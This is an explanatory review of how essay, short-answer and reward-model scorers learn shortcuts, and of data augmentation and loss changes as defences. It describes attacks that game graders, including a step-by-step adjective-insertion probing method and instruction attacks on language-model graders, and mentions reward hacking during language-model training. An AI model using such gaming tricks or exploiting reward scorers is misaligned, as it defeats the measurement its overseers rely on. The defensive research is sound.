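# Data augmentation and loss-function changes as defences against shortcut learning in text scoring models

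## How text scoring models learn shortcuts and how the two defences work

A text scoring model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that reads a text, often together with a question, and returns a score. Testing companies use such models to mark essays, search engines use them to order results, and AI developers use them to rate the answers of language models during training. The models learn from examples that people have already judged, and they learn to reward whatever tends to accompany a good score in those examples. This includes quality, but also surface features such as length, certain keywords and a confident tone. A student, a website owner or a language model in training can then raise the score by supplying the surface features alone. The two standard remedies are to add training examples in which the surface feature and a good score do not occur together (data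 augmentation), and to change the quantity that training minimises so that relying on the feature reduces that quantity less (loss-function shaping).

### Three scorers and what training minimises

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies the term "text scoring model" to search models and reward models because each gives a text a single number for comparison with other texts. Exam-marking models also fit this description. These models differ mainly in the labels they learn from, and therefore in their loss, the measure of output error that training reduces.

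A text scoring model learns from responses that people have graded. Much of the research uses the ASAP collection, from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, which contains high-school students' responses to eight questions, with two human marks for each response. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) built one scoring model on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and trained it on squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted and human grades, averaged over the essays. A one-point error gives a loss of 1, and a two-point error gives a loss of 4. For class labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", developers normally use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when that probability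 is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1.

A search ranker scores how relevant a passage is to a query. Tamber and colleagues trained theirs on queries that each came with one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. A softmax function turns the eight scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the relevant passage, so training raises that passage's score relative to the other seven.

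A reward model learns from human preferences between two answers to the same prompt. Its loss is the ranker's loss with only two candidates:

−log sigmoid(s(better) − s(worse))

Here s is the score, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.127 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 2.127 when it trails by 2 points. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Developers then use the reward model to train a language model. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers. The scores may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

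None of these losses depends on how a model arrives at its score. A model that evaluates arguments and a model that counts words have the same loss if they output the same scores.

### Shortcuts, attacks and two ways to fail

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the score in the training data but isn't what the developers want to measure. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. Under the survey's definition, a model takes a shortcut when its decisions rest on a spurious correlation.

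The survey separates correlations that hold in the world from correlations that come from how the data was collected. The correlation between essay length and score could be both. Writers with more to say tend to write longer essays, and the correlation would be stronger in a dataset whose weak essays came mostly from a shorter exam. The relevance of length also depends on the task. If a question asks for a detailed account, length is partly a fair sign of quality, which makes it harder to deal with than a keyword unrelated to quality.

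The length shortcut in reward models probably starts with the raters who supply the preferences. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Length is one of many shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also lists overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace.

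An attack changes a text to raise its score without making it better. For example, someone might attack a ranker by pasting the search query into an irrelevant passage. Tamber and colleagues point out that success is easier to define for attacks on scorers than for attacks on chatbots, where people can argue over what counts as a harmful reply. The attack has worked if the irrelevant passage now outranks a relevant one, or if an answer that people rejected now outscores the one they chose.

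Singla and colleagues examined three neural essay-scoring models and found two kinds of failure in all of them. One was overstability, which means that large damage to a text hardly changes its score. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words, to find the words that contributed least, and then deleted them. One model compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, and its scores changed by less than 1% when 40% of the words were deleted. In another test, they kept only the 40% of words that contributed most and shuffled them. The three models had given the original essay 25, 16 and 4 points out of 30, and they gave the shuffled words 26, 15 and 5.

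A scorer is oversensitive if a few words move the score a lot. Singla and colleagues searched for such words automatically. They started with "the the the" and swapped in the words that moved scores furthest in the desired direction across batches of essays. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised the scores of all the essays on one question by an average of half the scale when a scoring model called SkipFlow graded them. On five other questions, three-word additions raised between 43% and 100% of SkipFlow's scores. Some of the effective words were rare in the training essays and had appeared with only a few of the possible grades. For example, "homesickness" appeared with the top grade on one question.

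Two experienced human raters compared altered essays with the originals. They thought the damaged essays should lose marks in nearly all cases, and the essays with added words should lose a little.

Oversensitivity and overstability can have the same cause. If a model bases its score on a small set of words, deleting other words changes the score little, while adding a few words from the set changes it a lot. Developers can use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a text that differ in one chosen respect, against both failures, but each requires different pairs. Correcting oversensitivity requires pairs in which the text changes but the score should not rise, while correcting overstability requires a second version that is worse and should score lower.

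### Why training settles on a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together cases of shortcut learning that researchers had described under several names. Its smallest example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by location. The training pictures could also be classified by shape, or by the number of white pixels because the moons were smaller, so nothing in them singled out the rule a person would have used.

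Geirhos and colleagues write that a network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method together decide which rule it learns. Data augmentation changes the training data, and loss-function shaping changes the loss function. They consider more data of the same kind a poor substitute, because large datasets also contain systematic biases. They also observe that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

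A small example shows how a model can learn length as a shortcut. Suppose that 50 of 100 essays are good and 50 are bad, and that 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones are long. The rule "long means good" is right for 90 essays, the 45 long good ones and the 45 short bad ones. A model that gives every essay a 0.5 chance of being good has an average cross-entropy of 0.693. A model that uses only length, giving long essays a 0.9 chance and short essays a 0.1 chance, reduces the average to 0.325, less than half the original loss.

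Most of the remaining loss comes from the ten exceptions, the long bad essays and the short good ones. A large network may memorise them, which the Darmstadt survey gives as a reason why models with very many parameters are especially prone to shortcuts. Models also tend to rely on a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier, and argument quality is much noisier to detect than length.

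Wang and colleagues have more recently applied the same idea to reward models. They hypothesise that when truthfulness, relevance, concision and tone are compressed into a single number, the features that survive best are those that are easy to represent, such as length. They base this on their reading of other people's experiments. They also give more weight to optimisation than Geirhos and colleagues, whose 2020 account was mainly about models that are given unfamiliar data when conditions change. A language model in training produces the unfamiliar data itself, because each step moves it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any that people compared.

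### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they held back from training. These essays have the same mix of long and short as the training essays, so "long means good" is right for about 90% of them as well. A marker that judged content, and erred on one essay in ten whatever its length, would also score 90%. The two markers' accuracy differs only on essays that break the length rule, where the rule scores 0% and the content marker still scores 90%, or on essays that someone has changed. For example, if the author of every bad essay pads it, the length rule passes all 50 bad essays and its accuracy drops to 45%.

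A stronger shortcut can make a model look more accurate. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) planted surface features in the data of misinformation detectors, models that judge whether a text is true. One detector's accuracy rose towards 100% as the planted feature came to match the label in nearly every example.

The three essay markers that Singla and colleagues examined had also passed the normal test. Their agreement with human graders was between 0.74 and 0.78 on quadratic weighted kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet they gave a scrambled remnant of an essay almost the same score as the original. Adding any number of ordinary essays to the test set would not have exposed this. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data but still have a clear right answer, such as a bad essay that has been padded.

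### What each defence does to the 100 essays

Data augmentation adds labelled examples, either altered or invented, to the training data. Here a developer could make a padded copy of every bad essay and label the copy bad. The set would then have 100 long essays, of which 45 are good, and the rule "long means good" would be right for 90 of the 150 essays.

Loss-function shaping can leave the essays unchanged. In one version, the developer first trains a bias-only model, a weak model that is given only the suspected shortcut, in this case length. Each essay then gets a weight of 1 minus the probability that this model assigns to its true label. A long good essay gets 0.1 and a long bad essay gets 0.9. The 45 long good essays therefore have a total weight of 45 × 0.1 = 4.5, and the 5 long bad essays have the same total, 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The short essays balance in the same way, so length no longer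 predicts the label in the weighted data.

| Training set | Long, good | Long, bad | Short, good | Short, bad | "Long means good" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essays | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90 of 100 |
| With padded copies of the bad essays | 45 | 55 | 5 | 45 | 90 of 150 |
| Reweighted (total weights) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 of 18 |

Of the 50 short essays in the augmented set, 45 are bad, so a marker can still treat shortness as a bad sign. Adding shortened copies of the good essays would help, but they are harder to label than padded copies of bad essays, because cutting a good essay may well spoil it, while padding leaves a bad one bad.

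Reweighting fixes that problem, but it reduces the total weight from 100 to 18 and puts half of it on the ten exceptions. Each exception now counts nine times as much as a typical essay, even though some may look like exceptions only because a human marker graded them wrongly.

### The forms of loss-function shaping

Developers have five common ways to change the loss:

- Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which is small where a bias-only model already predicts the label.
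- Combining with a bias-only model means multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of the bias-only model during training, computing the loss on the product, and using the main model alone afterwards.
- Penalising score differences within pairs adds a term for the gap between two versions of a text that deserve the same score, such as an answer and its paraphrase.
- Penalising correlation with a feature adds a term that grows as the scores line up with, say, length.
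- Training on worst-case perturbations shifts the numerical representations of the words slightly in a direction that raises the loss, and then minimises the loss on the shifted text along with the original.

Data augmentation and loss-function changes can overlap. Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples made to fool it, can add those examples as ordinary training data or use them in an extra loss term.

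*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) explains the reasoning behind the product of two models. Suppose that, among essays with the same true grade, length is independent of everything else in the essay. The probability of a grade given the whole essay is then proportional to its probability given the length, times its probability given everything else, divided by how common the grade is. The last factor drops out when the grades are equally common, as they are among the 100 essays. Developers usually cannot remove the shortcut from a text, so they take the length part from the bias-only model and leave the rest to the main model.

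When a long essay is good, the bias-only model already gives "good" a probability of 0.9, so a main model that gives even odds incurs little loss. When a long essay is bad, the same even odds leave the combined probability of "bad" at only 0.1, and the main model has much more to correct. However, the independence assumption is doubtful for essays. Among good essays, the longer ones may also have fuller arguments, in which case the method discounts some real evidence of quality along with the padding.

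Building a bias-only model normally requires someone to identify the bias first. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by training a weak model with ordinary cross-entropy, freezing it, and then training the main model through the product of the two models' outputs. The weak model is expected to find the shortcuts by itself. It may also find some legitimate evidence, which gives the main model less reason to learn that evidence.

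Pair penalties are more direct, and developers can make them one-sided. Tamber and colleagues make an adversarial copy of each training text and add a penalty only if the copy scores higher than the original. The penalty grows with the square of the excess. This addresses oversensitivity. A plain penalty on score differences does nothing for overstability and could worsen it, since a model that gives every text the same score incurs no penalty. The ordinary loss has to counteract this effect, and the developer has to choose how much weight to give the loss and the penalty.

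Several methods for reward models resemble correlation penalties. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one, ODIN, that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, then trains the language model on the quality part alone.

Worst-case perturbation is the only one of the five forms that doesn't require a suspected feature, a weak model to find one, or a chosen way of altering texts. Tamber and colleagues shift the word representations to a random point within a small radius of the originals, then take a single step that raises the loss. The radius sets the strength of the training and keeps the shifted text close to the original, whereas a padded essay can be twice as long as the original. Wang and colleagues conclude from work on reward models that, for a pervasive shortcut such as length, fitting and correcting that specific bias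 often works better than generic robustness training.

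## Short-answer graders trained on fake answers

A short-answer grader scores responses of a few words or sentences on whether they are factually correct, normally ignoring spelling, grammar and style. Data augmentation is easy for these graders because a developer can create wrong answers by scrambling a correct one or copying random words from the question, then label them zero without asking a human marker. Two experiments, published in 2020 and 2025, added such fake answers to the training data without changing the loss function.

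### Twenty-five ways to make a wrong answer

In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) used the short-answer counterpart of the ASAP essay collection. It has ten questions on chemistry, biology, physics and English, each with between 1,278 and 1,808 graded training answers. The top mark is 2 or 3, depending on the question.

Ding and colleagues needed answers that were certainly wrong. Many existing attacks on language models changed a text while keeping its meaning, for example by swapping in synonyms, which would leave a correct answer correct. The researchers instead generated 25,000 wrong answers, 1,000 with each of 25 methods. Two methods drew letters or dictionary words at random. Twenty more strung together fragments of one to five letters or words, taken either from a general collection of English texts or from real student answers to the same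 question. Of the remaining three, one listed nouns connected with the question, one shuffled the words of correct answers, and one used the language model GPT-2 to continue from the opening words of student answers.

One of the questions asks how pandas in China resemble koalas in Australia and how both differ from pythons. A noun list for this question begins "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python". A student who knows the topic but not the answer might well write something like this. Ding and colleagues also included random letters, which nobody would submit in an exam, as a minimum test that any sound grader should pass.

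They tested two graders. One was a support vector machine, a classifier that used the 10,000 most common letter sequences, the 10,000 most common word sequences and the length of the answer. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processed the words in order and also used their spelling. On real answers, the neural network agreed more closely with human marks, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.67 for the support vector machine.

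The ranking was reversed on the fakes. Ding and colleagues counted a fake as rejected only if it scored zero. The feature-based grader rejected about 77% of the fakes and the neural network only about 53%. Fakes made from real student answers earned credit more often than fakes made from general English. The feature-based grader did worst on shuffled correct answers, giving at least partial credit to up to 60% of them, presumably because they still contain every word of a correct answer.

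### Why random letters earned full marks

On one chemistry question, the feature-based grader gave credit to more than 90% of the random-letter answers. The neural network did the same on a physics question. One string the feature-based grader accepted was "nswvtnvakgxpm".

Ding and colleagues looked for the features behind these scores and found that the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" ranked highest. "ns" occurs in "constant" and "nv" in "investigation", both likely words in a correct answer about an experiment, and "kg" is the abbreviation for kilogram. The random string happens to contain all three pairs.

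Letter sequences help the grader recognise misspelled words. A student who writes "bambboo" knows what pandas eat, and the misspelling shares the sequences "bam" and "amb" with the correct word. An earlier experiment found that graders with such features kept their accuracy even when half the words were misspelled. The letter sequences are therefore a shortcut that helps the grader score honest answers, and removing them would make that scoring worse.

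Letter pairs do not explain why the grader accepted almost every random string on one question but rejected most of them on other questions. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, using three of the ten questions, answers in English, German, French and Spanish, and a grader that closely resembled the feature-based one. Its rejection rate depended heavily on the question and on the training answers. After training on 300 English answers per question, it accepted every fake made from general English words on two of the three questions.

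Their figures suggest that graders reject fewer fakes when zeros are rare in the training set. In three of the six training sets for the physics question, human markers had given zero to fewer than a fifth of the answers. Graders trained on those sets rejected 0%, 18% and 19% of the fakes made from single general-language words. In the other three sets, about a third or more of the answers had a zero, and the graders rejected 71%, 88% and 93%. A fake of this kind contains little that the grader has seen before, so it probably gets something like a default score, which is above zero if zeros were rare in training. An exception is the grader trained on the full English set for the chemistry question, which rejected all of these fakes even though only 13% of its training answers had a zero.

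If this explanation is right, adding fake answers to the training data both trains the grader on particular tricks and supplies zero-scored answers where the real data has too few.

### Changing features, adding fakes and filtering

Ding and colleagues first added the 1,000 most frequent grammatical relations between words, such as an adjective modifying a particular noun, to the feature-based grader's inputs. They hoped this would help it detect answers with no sentence structure. Rejection rose by less than 2%, and by even less on the GPT-2 fakes, which were grammatical. Adding sequences of word classes (noun, verb and so on) did not help, and made the grader worse at rejecting fakes from general English.

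Removing features worked much better. Without letter sequences and single words, the grader had only sequences of two to five words and answer length. It then rejected every fake of most types but still accepted some built from word sequences, at rates below 40%. Removing the letter-level input from the neural network improved its rejection of letter fragments and random words by about 15%, but the network stayed very vulnerable to most other fakes.

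A grader that doesn't use letter sequences rejects nonsense more reliably, but it can't recognise misspellings such as "bambboo", so it also marks down students who know the answer but spell badly. Ding and colleagues warn that this could discriminate against particular groups of students.

Next they tried data augmentation, adding 1,000 fakes of a single type to the training data and testing the feature-based grader on all types. Because each question had at most 1,808 real answers, the fakes made up more than a third of the enlarged training set. Shuffled correct answers were the best type to add. They improved average rejection across all types of fakes, and they reduced agreement with human marks on real answers less than adding grammatical features or removing vulnerable ones did.

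A small example shows why shuffling would be so effective. "Pandas like to eat bamboo" is correct, and the fake "bamboo Pandas eat like to" gets a zero. Both contain the same words and almost the same letter sequences, so the grader cannot use either kind of feature to tell them apart. It can use the word sequence "eat bamboo", which appears only in the correct answer. Training on many such counterfactual pairs should shift weight from single words to word sequences, which random letters and noun lists mostly lack. The effect is similar to deleting the vulnerable features, but the grader can still use letter sequences where they help with a misspelled word.

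Shuffled answers did well in a held-out test, which used types of fake that were absent from training. However, most of the 25 types are jumbles, so training on one and testing on another is a fairly mild test of whether a defence carries over. Ding and colleagues also ran the held-out test only on the feature-based grader, which was already the harder of the two to fool. They called adversarial training the most promising countermeasure, but the grader remained vulnerable and lost a little accuracy on real answers.

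The last countermeasure was a filter that would send suspicious answers to a teacher before they reached the grader. One version used a spell checker to count words not in a dictionary. It caught letter-based fakes well and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of real answers, or roughly 22 on a question with 599 test answers. The other version flagged any answer to which a simple language model assigned zero probability, which in practice meant any answer containing a word absent from the training answers. It caught more fakes but also flagged over half of the real answers, around 300 on the same question.

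Neither filter is much use against shuffled answers, the type of fake that fooled the feature-based grader most often. Shuffling doesn't create misspelled words, and the language model scored each word separately, so it gave a shuffled answer the same rating as the original. The filters work best on fakes that a teacher would spot immediately.

### A medical grader that copies the nearest known answer

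*ACTA* (Suen, Yaneva and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of grader, developed by the US National Board of Medical Examiners for exam questions that present a patient's case and ask, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. ACTA finds the most similar response that a human has already graded and copies that grade, rather than calculating one from the features of the new response.

Training teaches the system which responses to treat as similar. It takes every pair of responses to the same question and uses a language model to turn each response into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so two vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0. The loss for a pair is:

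same × distance² + (1 − same) × max(0, margin − distance)²

Here "same" is 1 if both responses are correct or both are incorrect, and 0 otherwise. Suen and colleagues set the margin to 0.5. Two correct responses at a distance of 0.2 give a loss of 0.04, and training draws them closer together. A correct and an incorrect response at the same distance give a loss of 0.09, and training pushes them apart until their distance reaches 0.5 and the loss is zero.

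ACTA compares each new response with all the stored responses to that question. If the closest one is similar enough, ACTA gives the new response the same grade. Otherwise a human rater grades it. In their main tests, Suen and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95. When ACTA was trained on 80% of the data for 71 exam questions, about 170 of some 2,500 test responses still needed a human rater.

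With this design, a cheater doesn't need to write a correct answer, only a response that is closer to a stored correct answer than to anything else. An obvious way to try this is to list several diagnoses, only one of them correct. Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues (2025), in *The vulnerability of AI-based scoring systems to gaming strategies*, tested six strategies on a grader of this type. Four used words from the case description, chosen in different ways, and one used a summary of the case written by GPT-3.5. These five succeeded between 6% and 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers in this way, succeeded 57% of the time.

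### Training ACTA on three cheating strategies

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether training on fake answers would protect ACTA. The team, from the National Board of Medical Examiners and Kennesaw State University, had 36,735 real responses to 71 questions, written by 24,235 students at medical schools in the US and Canada.

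The researchers simulated three strategies for producing fake answers. The first fills the response with words from the case description, the second submits a ChatGPT summary of the case, and the third mixes a correct answer with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count a mixed answer as incorrect. The full procedure produced far more fakes than the researchers could use, so they kept a random 5% from each strategy, which left 14,657 fakes made of case words, 573 summaries and 584 mixed answers. Three fakes were identical to real correct responses, but the researchers labelled them incorrect like the rest.

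In one experiment, the researchers trained ACTA on 70% of the fake answers from each strategy and tested it on the rest. In the other, they trained it on two strategies and tested it on the third, the held-out attack. The table gives the false positive rates, the share of fakes that ACTA accepted as correct. The last column gives the total number of fakes from the other two strategies, which were available for training in the held-out test.

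| Strategy | Fakes | Before training on fakes | Trained on all three | Tested strategy held out | Fakes from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 14,657 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 1,157 |
| Summary of the case | 573 | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 15,241 |
| Mixed answers | 584 | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 15,230 |

Training on all three strategies reduced every rate by more than 70%, and the rate for mixed answers by about 90%. Accuracy on real responses barely changed, with an F1 score of 0.98 before and after. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. ACTA avoids the trade-off that Ding and colleagues faced partly because the real answers are short. "Guillain-Barré syndrome" looks nothing like a string of words from a case description, whereas a schoolchild's explanation of an experiment can look a lot like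 a shuffled version of itself.

The fakes can help ACTA in two ways. The loss pushes them away from correct responses, and they are also added to the stored responses, so a new fake may match an old one and receive its "incorrect" label. Two random selections of words from the same case will often share many words, so the test on familiar strategies partly measures how well ACTA recognises near-copies of its training examples. The test also uses few fakes for two of the strategies, about 172 summaries and 175 mixed answers (the 30% kept for testing), so the rates of 3.6% and 4.1% correspond to six or seven accepted fakes each.

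### Why training did not protect against words from the case

The held-out results vary much more. Results for summaries and mixed answers improved nearly as much as when ACTA had trained on them. Results for fakes made of case words did not improve. Their rate rose slightly, from 6.1% to 6.7%, a change small enough that retraining alone could explain it.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each strategy fools the untrained grader. They argue that strategies that fool it more often make better training material, and that this is why including mixed answers greatly improved the defence against the other two, weaker strategies, while training on those two helped less against mixed answers.

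Their own figures contradict this. Summaries and mixed answers were the two strongest strategies, but training on both did not reduce the rate for case words. Training on case words and summaries, the two weakest, reduced the rate for mixed answers from 43.5% to 6.7%. This was the largest improvement in the held-out test, both in percentage points and proportionally.

The number of fakes fits the results better. ACTA had only 1,157 fakes to train on when case words were held out, but more than 15,000 in the other two tests, nearly all of them case words. Summaries and random case words both come from the case description, so one would expect protection against either to carry over to the other. It carried over only from case words, the larger set, to summaries.

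The starting rates also matter, because ACTA already rejected 94% of the case-word fakes before any training, which left less room for improvement than with mixed answers. This can't be the whole reason, since training on all three strategies cut the acceptance rate from about 6% to 1.7%. Training on equal numbers of fakes from each strategy would help separate the effect of the number of fakes from the effect of their type. The experiment shows that a defence can carry over to a new strategy, but not why.

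It is also unclear what ACTA learned about mixed answers from fakes that were almost all lists of case words. It may have learned to treat long responses as wrong, since correct diagnoses are usually a few words long and most of the fakes were probably longer. The defence would then have introduced length as a new shortcut. This would hardly affect the F1 score, because few honest students write long answers to these questions, but those who do could lose marks. A test on unusually long correct answers from real students would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't include one.

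### Combining several models, and the comparison with GPT-4

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues repeated both experiments with four other language models, trained on medical or scientific texts, in place of the one that produces ACTA's vectors, and got similar results. With the tested strategy held out, the four models accepted between 6.0% and 6.4% of case-word fakes, between 3.6% and 4.7% of summaries, and between 8.0% and 9.3% of mixed answers. The study lists identical starting rates for all the models, apparently those of ACTA, so it doesn't show how much each of the four improved.

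They then combined the models, either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which gives each model's output a weight and keeps the weights small. With all strategies in training, regression lowered the rates to 1.4%, 2.9% and 3.5%. With the tested strategy held out, the rate for case words fell to 4.0%, the only clear improvement for that strategy in any held-out test. Combining the models did not help with mixed answers. Regression accepted 6.8% of them and the majority vote 7.6%, against 6.7% for ACTA alone. Combining models helps when they make different mistakes, but they may well all make the same mistake on a response that contains the correct diagnosis.

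The last comparison was with GPT-4, a general language model that had not been trained on the fakes. It did best when the prompt contained only the question and the response. GPT-4 accepted 11% of the case-word fakes, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers, which were the fakes ACTA had accepted most often.

These percentages come from samples of only 100 responses. If a grader accepts one fake in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 5%, which includes the 4.1% that ACTA reached on mixed answers after training. GPT-4 was also worse at grading real responses. It graded 93% of them correctly and accepted about 6% of the incorrect responses.

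GPT-4's explanations of its grades suggest a different weakness. When a response consisted of vague words from the case, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. It also accepted "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" where the correct answer was "sleep study", because the symptoms fitted. A grader that can solve the question may supply the answer that a response lacks. Language-model graders can also follow instructions, so a student could try to cheat by putting instructions in a response. *GradingAttack* (2026) and *"Important" You should give me full credits!* (2026) both study attacks on language-model graders.

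### Attacks that read as ordinary language

All the fakes used in training so far are either nonsense or obviously not an attempt at a single answer, but a cheater can be less obvious. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues describe an experiment by Willms and Padó (2022) in which writing a wrong answer two or three times was enough to make a neural grader accept it. Their own dataset also includes fakes made with a 2023 attack that inserts adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers.

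Before the exam, the attacker takes wrong answers that the grader correctly rejects and inserts common adjectives before the nouns or common adverbs before the verbs. The attacker then submits the altered answers and notes which words most often turn a rejection into an acceptance. The attacker doesn't need to know how the grader works, only to submit answers repeatedly and see the verdicts, which students can do whenever a school uses the same grader for practice exercises. In the exam, the student adds the successful words to any answer they are unsure of.

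The attack's designers tested it on the language models BERT and T5, which they had trained on school science answers and on three related tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by between 8 and 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. Most of the effective adjectives were either much more common in correct training answers than in incorrect ones or almost absent from the training data. The essay markers that Singla and colleagues examined were similarly vulnerable to rare words. Correct science answers contained an average of 1.1 adjectives and incorrect ones 0.8, and the models seem to have learned from this small difference.

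Seven experienced university graders then judged 30 answers to the science questions. Four saw the original wrong answers and three saw the same answers with words inserted. The graders found the altered answers less natural, but didn't rate them as more correct or more suspicious. Graders who saw the originals wanted to take action over suspected cheating in 14 of 120 judgements, and those who saw the altered versions in 5 of 90. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because there were so few graders and they disagreed widely about what looked suspicious. But the results make it unlikely that human graders would catch most of these answers.

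Defences designed to catch nonsense are of little use against inserted adjectives. Every inserted word is in the dictionary, so a spelling filter doesn't flag it. The words are in a grammatical order, so a grader trained to reject shuffled answers has no basis for rejecting these. Removing single words as features might help a feature-based grader, but BERT and T5 have no feature list from which a developer could delete the adjectives.

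Data augmentation could still work if the added examples matched the attack. A developer could insert adjectives into wrong answers and keep their label at zero. They would also have to insert adjectives into correct answers and leave those labels unchanged. Otherwise extra adjectives would become a sign of a wrong answer, and the grader would penalise students who write descriptively. Adding only wrong answers to the training data, as in the experiments with ACTA and the ASAP questions, carries this risk whenever the fakes share features with some honest students' writing.

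The attack's designers consider adversarial training one of the most promising defences, but they note that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary answers and tends not to protect against new attacks. They therefore mainly recommend measures outside training. Developers are advised to check the training data for features that happen to accompany good grades, and to limit how often students can submit answers for feedback, since the attack depends on many trial submissions.

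They also recommend passing uncertain cases to a human. Before the attack, BERT rejected most of the vulnerable answers with a probability of only 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.8 to 1 for most other wrong answers. It accepted the altered versions with similarly low confidence, so a confidence threshold would have caught many of them. ACTA's similarity threshold works on the same principle. These human graders need training too, because graders who saw only unaltered answers tended to suspect badly written and incorrect ones. Without guidance on what an attack looks like, graders are liable to accuse weak students and students with poor English.

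## Essay and speaking-test markers

Altered essays are harder to label than fake short answers, which get a zero. A good essay with a few damaged sentences still deserves some marks, and someone has to decide how many. Some researchers who retrained essay markers asked human raters to score the altered essays, while others assumed the score should stay the same. Another team left the marker as it was and trained separate detectors. A 2026 method for speaking tests changes the loss function and uses no altered responses.

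### How three essay markers arrived at their scores

Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients, which divides each score among the essay's words, to find out why their three essay markers were both overstable and oversensitive. The method starts from an empty essay, which should score zero, and turns it into the real one in small steps by scaling up the numbers that represent the words. At each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each word, then averages these responses over all the steps. The resulting contributions, some of which are negative, add up to the essay's score.

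In an essay about censorship in libraries, the SkipFlow marker gave no credit to any word after roughly the first 30% of the text. The marker that compares essays with stored examples credited words throughout, but mostly function words such as "to", "of" and "are". The BERT marker gave most of the credit to the symbols that mark the beginning and end of a text. Shuffling the sentences changed the three markers' scores by 10%, 2% and 3%, and about half of the changed scores went up. Singla and colleagues concluded that all three behaved like bag-of-words models, which respond to the words in a text and largely ignore their order.

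The markers also gave credit to "the world is flat" when it opened an essay. The words "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered scores while "demonstration" raised them, so the results didn't support the common belief that automatic markers reward obscure vocabulary. This may depend on the marker. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested five markers on gibberish from BABEL, a program that builds essays out of obscure words and three chosen keywords. On a question marked out of 60, SkipFlow gave the gibberish about 22 points and a BERT-based marker gave it 53.

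### Detecting altered essays instead of retraining the marker

Kabra and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the attribution study, had already tried retraining scoring models. They devised 15 ways of altering essays, such as adding song lyrics, repeating sentences or breaking the grammar, and asked 200 people to score essays altered in eight of these ways. The average deduction ranged from 16% for repeated sentences to 40% for broken grammar. They then retrained the models on equal numbers of original and altered essays, labelling each altered essay with its original score minus the average human deduction, which was two points for broken grammar.

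This labelling trains a marker to lower scores for damage, though it deducts the same amount from every essay with a given type of damage. The gains were marginal, both on the type of alteration used in training and on other types. Deductions for altered essays grew a little, but so did the share of altered essays that scored higher than their originals. Kabra and colleagues count that rise as an improvement, although it is a worse result by their own definition.

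Singla and colleagues chose detection, citing two other papers as evidence that adversarial training doesn't work against attacks on markers. One was the short-answer study by Ding and colleagues, but they had called adversarial training the most promising countermeasure they tried, despite its limits. Singla and colleagues also chose detection because testing companies were starting to score essays without any human check, and a detector would let the companies send only suspicious essays to a person.

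The detector for added words relies on the attributions. Words that Singla and colleagues had added to raise or lower a score received about three times the attribution of ordinary words, so the researchers trained a small recurrent network to recognise the pattern. The test essays contained different added words from the training essays, but the same search procedure produced both sets, so the test did not cover a new kind of attack. Across all 24 combinations of marker and question, the detector was right 94.3% of the time on average. On one question it reached 99%, compared with 60% for a detector that used BERT's representation of the text. Because the detector also learns from invented examples, the researchers had in effect applied data augmentation to a second model instead of the marker.

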